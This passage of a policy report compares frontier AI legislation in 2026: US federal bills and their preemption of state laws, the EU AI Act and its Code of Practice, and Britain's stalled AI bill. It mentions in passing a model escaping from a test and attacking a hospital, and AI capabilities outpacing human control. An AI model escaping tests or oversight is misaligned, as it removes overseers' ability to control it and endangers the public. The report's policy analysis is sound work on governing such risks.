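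The FTC's part of the order is even less of a threat to the frontier laws. In July the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. SB 53 requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, but it doesn't dictate how a model answers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, also argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Its director, Alan Butler, has said the president lacks that authority too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

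The administration has had more success with political pressure. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the state senate after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable". Fiefia later unseated a state senator (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), so he may well try again. Such pressure has clear limits, since New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 seven months later.

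### June: the Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious attempt of 2026 at a federal frontier AI law. On 4 June they released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a discussion draft, which let them collect comments before introducing a bill.

For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use and sell AI. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says the three-year limit was meant to make Congress return to the subject. It also says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and preempt California's law on training data and part of its law on watermarks.

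The word "federalize" understates the draft's effect on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft didn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal duties, but state legislatures could no longer have strengthened them.

In return, the draft offered a fairly strong federal system. CAISI would have become the regulator, with $100 million a year, nearly seven times its current $15 million. Every developer with revenue above $500 million would have needed a licensed IVO to assess how it managed catastrophic risk. The draft also banned retaliation against whistleblowers.

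Safety groups attacked the preemption clause at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. ARI had already begun an advertising campaign against it in Trahan's home state. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet introduced, but advised Congress not to pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

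### July: section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors took some of this advice. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, apply general laws such as those on privacy and consumer protection, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, objected to the June draft but now supports the bill, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

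The clause is narrower than the June version but harsher in one way, because it has no end date. If the federal rules proved weak, states would have to wait for Congress to change them. Roll Call reported in September that the bill had a three-year limit, but that seems to describe the earlier draft.

Section 9 has no delayed start either, so its ban on state rules would apply upon enactment, while large developers would have a year to write their federal safety frameworks. For up to a year, neither California nor the federal government could make a developer keep a framework. Congress could easily avoid this by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal one begins.

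The word "new" could also lead to a lawsuit. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the clause supports that reading because it bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them. But California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new, since they were in force before Congress acted. A court would probably side with the sponsors, but Congress could avoid the dispute by naming the laws it means to cover.

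The most serious problem is that part of the clause covers more companies than the bill regulates. The federal duty to report incidents applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but the ban on state reporting rules applies to safety and security incidents involving any "AI model". In the earlier example, a rival distilled Model B into a small model that falls well below that threshold. If someone stole the small model, its developer would have no federal duty to report the theft, and no state could create one. Limiting section 9 to developers that the Act covers would close this gap.

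The bill would also require fewer companies to have an IVO than the June draft would have, and it drops the draft's whistleblower protection. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that employees would have no way to report violations of the new system. State whistleblower laws would probably survive, since section 9 doesn't list them.

The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July. Neither committee appears to have voted on it.

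### September and October: the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Three senators have been negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on their draft. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

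Under a duty of care, unlike the duties in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a company could follow its published framework exactly and still break the law if a careful developer would have done more. This would make it pointless to write a vague framework, but companies would learn what the duty requires only as courts decided cases.

The senators couldn't agree on who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz cancelled a committee session before the August recess, and by 29 September the talks had stalled. He said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The senators had not published a text by mid-September.

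On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Their criticism was fair on both points, because the Act would license verifiers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before going to court. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

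### November: two proposals to keep stronger state laws

On 19 November, just over two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan called for "floor preemption" in a new summary of her bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, this would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal bill does, and apply the federal rules wherever state law was weaker or absent. The SAFE AI Act, a separate bill outlined the same day, would also keep stronger state laws. Neither the summary nor the outline changes a bill already before Congress.

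A federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in force, matters particularly in the SAFE AI Act. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and California could keep enforcing SB 53 during that time.

A federal floor raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective." Suppose a state requires developers to report incidents within 24 hours, but only if somebody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours but also cover incidents without injuries. The state rule would then be stricter on timing but narrower in scope. The simplest answer is to compare the rules one duty at a time and let both apply whenever a company can obey both. The hard cases would be those where the rules contradict each other, for example if a state required a company to publish a passage that federal officials had told it to keep secret.

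The table compares the four proposals from before the elections.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | State laws on developing AI models, for three years | New state duties in three areas, with no end date. Trahan now proposes a floor | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause |
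| Outside verification | Licensed IVOs for developers with revenue above $500 million | Yearly audits for large developers, and licensed IVOs for very large ones | In dispute | Evaluators without a licence |
| Power to stop a model | Court injunctions against developers that break the rules | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce | The government could block a release, subject to a court challenge | Only after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court |
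| Regulator | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | In dispute | No licensing body for evaluators |
| Progress | Discussion draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Referred to two House committees | Talks stalled in September | Never introduced |

Two smaller bipartisan bills take other approaches, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

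### One national standard or fifty state laws

Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House argues states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is an "inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, makes a milder case. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, he says he prefers uniform safety standards to a "fifty-state patchwork".

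The argument for federal rules over separate state ones has some merit. A model that escapes from a test in California can attack a hospital in Ohio, and only the federal government has the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers. If twenty states each required their own yearly audit, a developer's safety staff might spend more time on audits than on safety work.

So far, though, the burden is modest. Only three states have frontier laws, and they share most of their definitions. The December order emphasizes the burden on start-ups, but these laws place most of their duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year. Congress could also remove much of the duplication without setting a ceiling on state rules, by requiring states to accept a federal audit that covers the same ground as their own.

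Defenders of state laws say states can act while Congress is stuck. Carson describes them as a "backstop" during two decades in which Congress failed to regulate technology. The federal bills support his argument because they borrow heavily from state laws. California required safety frameworks before the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed them, and Illinois passed its audit requirement a few weeks before they introduced the bill. But the state laws have produced few results so far. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and California doesn't appear to have penalised anyone under it.

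Some state officials want federal rules as well. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Their request does not mean they would agree to give up state powers.

### China, and rules written by the companies

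Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that AI companies can regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium. This is a reasonable objection to a long pause by American companies alone. It applies much less to the bills in the table, none of which would impose a moratorium. Publishing a framework or hiring an auditor takes a frontier developer very little time. An emergency order could delay a developer by 45 days or more, but only if officials considered its model an imminent danger.

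Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks democracies can control the pace of AI with strong regulation while also slowing China. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes his proposal, which would slow China through chip export controls, action against distillation and better security at the laboratories. His company would benefit from most of these measures. The security proposal is still persuasive, because an American lead is worth little if a Chinese intelligence service can copy the models' weights.

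Another fear is that the largest companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, says that technology executives draft the laws that govern them and fund politicians through political action committees. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. The clearest example of a company drafting such rules is Anthropic's secret draft. Companies and campaign groups often send legislators draft bills, and developers know things about testing that congressional aides don't. But a clause that helps the company may pass because nobody else has read it. Publishing Anthropic's draft helped, because the company agreed to rewrite its preemption clause once critics could see it.

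The groups that want stricter rules mostly object to Congress's offer of weak federal duties in return for ending stronger state ones. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said of the June draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That is a good test, and the FRONTIER Act comes closer to passing it than its critics suggest. Its rules on stolen weights and its penalties would be stricter than those of any of the three states. It fails the test for companies such as the retailer, for smaller models, and during the first year. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would fix all three problems.

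### What the elections change

Democrats will control both chambers from January and decide which bills get committee hearings and votes. They could hold as many as 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, according to a letter from Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026). Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, would normally replace Cruz as its chair. She has said she opposes preempting state laws if the federal standard is too weak, so a bill like the Senate draft would be harder to get through the committee.

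Public opinion also favours action. A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 91% of Americans want the country to set safety guardrails for AI. The question was too broad to show much about which guardrails they want, or whether they think states should keep their own.

Democrats disagree on how strictly to regulate AI. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with them, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants to race China on AI while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are regulated (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, has praised Trahan's narrower bill.

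Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so even 56 united Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Hawley already wants mandatory testing, and Thune and Cruz have spent months negotiating a bill that would let the government block models. A deal is therefore possible, but the Republicans most interested in one have usually wanted preemption in return.

### A new committee for AI

The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are also debating how to pass AI rules soon. This is difficult partly because several committees can claim jurisdiction over AI. For example, Commerce oversees CAISI, while Armed Services and Intelligence oversee the NSA.

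In September Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper raised the idea in his 19 November letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the contenders for majority leader. He wants the winner to have a "day-one plan" for regulation that includes outside evaluation, and to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan prefers a committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Congress created in 1946.

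The main question is whether a new committee could write laws. The atomic energy committee could send bills directly to both chambers, which gave it great influence over nuclear policy. Many select committees can only investigate and make recommendations. Hickenlooper writes in his letter that his committee would "complement" the existing ones, which suggests it might leave the bills to them. An investigating committee could still be valuable, especially if it could demand documents about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. But hiring staff and settling its powers would take months, and Congress already has several detailed bills. It would be a mistake to delay those while senators argue about the new committee's membership.

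In the House, Moran, a Texas Republican, and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer are taking the more modest step of starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus has no formal powers, but it could help find the Republican votes that a bill would need.

### The president's veto

Trump can veto any bill that Congress passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means 67 senators if all of them vote. Even 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to join them. Trump doesn't appear to have threatened to veto a particular AI bill, but in September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

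The veto makes the choice between a floor and a ceiling harder. A floor would pass more easily through a Democratic House, but it would preserve the state laws that Trump's December order targets. A ceiling might win his signature but lose many Democratic votes. One possible compromise is a ceiling that applies only to the developers and subjects covered by the federal law. It would take effect only when the federal duties do, and would expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. This would give developers a single standard while returning powers to the states if the federal system failed.

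Delay in Congress strengthens the states' position. New York's law and the first part of Illinois's take effect two days before the current federal bills expire. Each month without a federal law gives developers more time to adapt to the state rules, which weakens the argument that those rules are unworkable.

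## Why the EU legislated and Britain has not

The EU was already negotiating an AI law when ChatGPT appeared, so lawmakers could add rules for frontier models to it. Britain had no such bill under way. Its governments have talked of introducing one since 2024, but they rely on American companies for access to models and have been wary of upsetting those companies.

### A late addition to the AI Act

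The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The draft regulated AI according to its use. Software that screened job applicants would face strict rules, for example, while a spam filter would face almost none. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme, because one model can do both jobs and its developer may not know which one a customer will use it for.

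EU governments added a short section on general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in December 2022 but left most of the detail for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed specific duties for developers of "foundation models". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled" that year to adapt the Act to generative models.

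In November 2023, weeks before the talks were due to end, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for these models. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The French and German governments hoped that two young developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, would catch up with their American competitors, and strict rules might have slowed the two companies down.

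Parliament's negotiators refused to drop the rules, and the two sides compromised in December 2023. Most models got light duties, and heavier ones applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a level that probably no European model had reached. The Act states the heavier duties in a few lines and leaves the detail to a code of practice. France, Germany and Italy therefore got the code they wanted, but it was backed by law.

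### Who wrote the Code, and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Companies, academics, campaign groups and governments commented on drafts. The final version was due by 2 May 2025, but the AI Office missed that date, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted. The Code came out on 10 July, which gave companies 23 days to decide whether to sign before their duties under the Act began.

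Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. A later European Commission list has 21 signatories, including Anthropic. Several signatories are small European firms far from the frontier, so which leading developers are missing matters more than the number of signatures.

Meta is the most prominent American company to refuse to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). He was right about some of the detail. For instance, the Act requires developers to evaluate their models, but the Code specifies when they should bring in outsiders to do it. This is a reason to contest only particular measures, and Meta still has to convince the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

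xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Its choice suggests that the safety measures were not the hardest part for every developer to accept. No Chinese company signed at all.

Companies that do not sign the EU code of practice have the same legal duties as signatories but less certainty about how to meet them. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. That gives companies a good reason to sign, and it explains why the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to do so.

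### Pressure from Washington and from European industry

The accusation was part of a wider dispute. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. In December his trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. The threats mainly concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online content and competition, but they made any further quarrel over technology riskier.

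European companies wanted changes too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, such as Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone the Act's main duties, including those on general-purpose models, for two years. The Commission refused, and Mistral signed the Code that month.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission nevertheless proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to delay and simplify parts of the Act. Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 7 May 2026 (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*, 2026). Members of Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

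| Part of the AI Act | Before the Omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | Most duties due in August 2026 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 for many systems |
| Banned practices | In force since February 2025 | Two more bans, from 2 December 2026 |
| Products built on the same company's model | Overlap between the AI Office and national authorities | The AI Office alone supervises them |
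| Duties of general-purpose model developers | In force since 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission fines on those developers | From 2 August 2026 | No change |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) covers the bans. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the main changes as new deadlines, clearer supervisory powers and measures to help the law work in practice.

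For frontier developers, the Omnibus mostly changed who supervises their products. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility when the same company, or group of companies, makes both the model and the product. If the invented company from the earlier examples sold a recruitment tool built on Model B, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool. If a German firm built the tool instead, a national authority would normally supervise the tool.

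The EU agreed to delay its rules for high-risk systems but not those for models, partly for practical reasons. According to Parliament's summary, the delay should ensure that the necessary standards are ready. Model developers already had the Code to follow, so they couldn't complain that they lacked standards. The model rules also cause European governments little political trouble at home, because few European companies train frontier models, while thousands of European manufacturers, banks and hospitals use high-risk systems. However, the model rules cause more trouble with Washington.

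### Britain's missing bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). The government did not publish a bill.

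American policy changed a few months later. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned other governments against excessive regulation, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the closing declaration. Three days later the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, leaving bias and freedom of speech to others. That month, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

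The plans also shrank. A witness told a committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the government had described the bill as being about "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected its scope to be too narrow to do much about systems such as ChatGPT, and cited rumours that the consultation would slip into the following year. By December 2025 a minister was telling MPs that the government wanted to balance growth with safety and "remain adaptable", according to the debate record on Parallel Parliament (2025).

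The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found AI only "in the margins of other proposals". One of those proposals would let businesses test new technologies under relaxed rules, nearly the opposite of what the manifesto had promised.

### Ministers change their tone

The summer's break-ins, and OpenAI and Anthropic's refusal to let UK AISI test new models, made this position harder to defend. By then Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and given his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and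 which risks they should cover.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was again testing the newest models. In the written version, published in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he credits weeks of work "with the labs and the US government", including a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland. He names Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain regained access without a law, but this required the involvement of ministers, diplomats and the King, and it may need to negotiate a similar deal for the next generation of models.

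A week later the government made its first serious move towards legal powers over AI developers by tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was nearing the end of its passage through Parliament. Officials presented the change as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

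Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause goes much further, letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refuse. A developer could come within the bill's scope as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith also objects that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause, which is a fair complaint about a power this broad.

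The clause would still be a poor substitute for a frontier AI law. If Smith's reading is right, it would cover Model B once a British power company relied on it, but probably not a more dangerous model that the developer used only in its California offices, because no essential service in Britain would depend on that model. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as proposed legislation.

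On 30 November Burnham took a stronger line, reading MPs part of a letter from UK AISI. It said that AI's capabilities could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute was highly uncertain. Burnham also told them that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the government in November than in the previous six months combined. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript.

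He then proposed four principles for international discussion. People should be able to control AI systems and intervene when they go wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, should check how developers manage those risks. Countries should try to maximise AI's benefits while keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to seek agreement on "global guardrails".

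These principles resemble EU signatories' existing commitments on reporting and verification. Burnham said that people in the industry, including at Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. But he did not attach a British bill to the principles, and an international agreement on them would still need national laws to make companies comply.

### Should the institute become a regulator?

Twelve days before that hearing, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned Burnham, had named ten gaps in Britain's rules. One gap listed in its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is the lack of any legal power to access models, require incident reports or stop a release. *Guardrails for growth* points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee any of these things. The committee has Labour,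 Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, so support for firmer rules isn't confined to one party.

People who want new powers disagree about who should hold them. ControlAI, a campaign group worried about superintelligence, wants to turn UK AISI into an independent statutory regulator that licenses frontier developers. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article on the Labour-supporting site LabourList, also proposed making the institute a regulator and having it enforce a ban on developing superintelligence.

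The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, wants UK AISI to be independent of ministers and to develop tests, promote international standards and support outside assessors, but not to become a regulator. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, told the Lords in June that he opposed having a single AI regulator. He would rather see existing regulators apply common principles in their own fields (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the same debate Lord Holmes, also a Conservative, called for an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" (Westminster Brief).

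Lord Harper's approach works well for uses of AI, because a medicines regulator understands hospitals better than an AI specialist would. It works badly when a model escapes from a test, because that problem belongs to no particular industry. The Blair institute's position is stronger. Engineers may be less willing to discuss a strange result with someone who could fine their employer for it. But Parliament could require developers to let UK AISI test their models and leave enforcement to another body, which would protect most of the cooperation UK AISI has built up.

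### What each government can bargain with

The EU can set conditions because developers want to sell to its roughly 450 million people. Britain has a much smaller market and little frontier development of its own, as researchers at the University of Surrey note. It does have a very good testing institute, close intelligence ties with the United States, and expertise that companies find useful.

Suppose the invented company makes a profit of $240 million a year in the EU and $60 million in Britain, and a new rule would cost it $100 million a year in staff, outside tests and delayed releases. The company would comply if the EU imposed the rule, but if only Britain did, it would do better to leave the British market.

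Britain's dependence on American models makes ministers more cautious still about regulating. In October researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used in 70% of websites. Smith uses this case to argue that Britain needs fast access to American models for its own defence. If Britain lost that access in a dispute over regulation, it could be less safe, at least in the short term.

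But once the company has spent the $100 million to satisfy the EU's AI Office, sending the same documents to the British government might cost it only $1 million or $2 million more. It would not give up $60 million in profit to avoid that expense. Britain's small market is therefore a good reason not to write demanding rules of its own, but a weak reason not to ask for the documents the EU already gets. The harder problem is that the US government might object to either policy.

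### Do EU rules change what companies do elsewhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can become global. A company that has to meet a strict standard in Europe may apply it everywhere, because maintaining two versions of a product costs more. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, suggests that Europe could shape how developers release open models through trade leverage and "the gravitational pull of the world's largest regulatory market".

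This should work better for some parts of frontier AI than for others. A company protects one set of weights and usually tests a model once for the whole world, so improving security or testing for Europe would protect people everywhere. But companies can easily release a model in some countries and not others. In 2024, Meta withheld its image-handling Llama models from the EU while offering them elsewhere.

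GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) provides the best evidence on releases. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

The researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 cases they found, mostly data protection law and especially its limits on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Britain had fewer delays, although its data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's. The researchers attributed the difference to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance in the EU.

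Smith cites the 7% figure as a warning about the new British clause. The study gives that argument only limited support, because the delays came from a different kind of law and became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any public release in either market. The study also can't rule out that the AI Act will cause delays, because the Act's duties on models had applied for only ten months and the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone. A developer that found the rules tolerable then might not now that it can be fined.

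The American government caused the largest recent interruption to European customers' access to frontier models when it applied export controls to Fable and Mythos in June. No European regulator had restricted either model. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to access than European regulation.

Safety frameworks are weaker evidence for a Brussels effect than they appear. Most leading developers now have one, and the Code requires signatories to write one. But Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before the AI Act was law, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised frameworks more than a year before the Code came out. The Code largely made an existing industry practice more detailed. With the Code in place, the leading developers weakened their promises to pause, so it has not stopped them from changing the part of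 their frameworks that would be most burdensome to keep.

The Code has had some influence on American policy. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat a developer as meeting state requirements if it had signed the Code or a testing agreement with CAISI. OpenAI probably expected to follow the Code anyway and wanted to avoid doing similar work twice.

Other effects would be hard to see because signatories send their full model reports to the AI Office in confidence. A company could have improved its security worldwide to satisfy European officials without outsiders knowing. The public evidence suggests that EU rules have changed what some developers write down and report, but there is little sign yet that they have affected which models companies build.

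### The case for each approach

The EU's main advantage is that its rules don't depend on a developer's goodwill. They stayed in place after American policy changed, Meta refused to sign the code of practice, and a simplification package postponed other parts of the AI Act.

Critics can reasonably reply that the rules took too long to arrive. Negotiators agreed on the model rules in December 2023, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Developers released several generations of models in those 32 months, and the AI Office still hasn't shown that it can test one well. Some of the delay was meant to give companies time to prepare, and the EU won't have to repeat it each time the Code changes. The AI Office's shortage of testers is more serious, but more funding and better pay could reduce it without another law.

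The British argument, by contrast, is that laws achieve little if officials don't understand what they are regulating. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College, Narayan (2026) compared the institute to the four factory inspectors the government appointed in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they had little effect because nobody could enforce them.

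Government expertise also brings benefits that don't depend on developers' compliance. In two pilot programmes, government specialists used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 security flaws in the software of 18 departments. Those repairs help protect the public from any attacker, including one using a Chinese open model that neither Britain nor the EU can withdraw.

However, the factory inspectors are an awkward example for a government without a frontier AI law, because the 1833 Act that created them also empowered them to enter mills and enforce the rules without the owner's consent. UK AISI has many more specialists than the inspectorate had at first, but it can examine a company's models only if the company agrees.
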